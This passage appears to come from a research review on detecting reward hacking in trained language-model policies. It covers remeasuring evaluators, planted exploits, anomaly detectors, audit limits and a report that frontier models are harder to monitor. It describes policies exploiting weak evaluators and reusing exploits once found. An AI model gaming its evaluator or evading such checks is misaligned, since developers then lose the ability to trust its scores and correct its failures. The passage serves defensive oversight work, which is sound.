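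An average improvement can hide serious failures. With Yao and colleagues' better reward, the 32B policy improved on average, but 26.4% of its responses became worse. They recommend separately examining the responses whose training score rose. If exploitation is more common among these than among all responses, training is favouring it.

The developer should also keep remeasuring the evaluator's accuracy. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, reports that a verifier's published calibration stops holding once a policy trains against it. The evaluator may also be too weak for the policy if using it to choose among responses no longer improves the results. Zhou and colleagues found that such selection, with GPT-4o as a fixed verifier, helped weak and medium generators most. Strong generators also make fewer errors, which leaves less room for improvement, so this comparison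 is most useful on problems that the policy still often gets wrong.

Planted exploits like those of Roth and colleagues can reveal cheating without relying on the evaluator's score. In their repeated word games, a model that had used an exploit once almost always used one again, so even one case deserves attention. But a policy that ignores the planted exploits may still be using others.

Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had already checked, but each detector did poorly on at least one task. Unusual behaviour can also be an improvement, so a developer should treat it as a reason to investigate.

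Even a good audit gives only an upper limit on the share of failures that developers have corrected. Canale distinguishes the failures that routine evaluation finds, those that an audit adds, and those that nobody finds. Suppose developers have corrected 90 failures and another 30 remain hidden. With routine evaluation alone, the share corrected appears to be 100%. An audit that finds half of the hidden failures lowers it to 86%, but the true share is 75%.

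The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). Audits of the strongest policies will therefore need checks that don't depend on a reader noticing mistakes, such as hidden program tests and computer-checked proofs.
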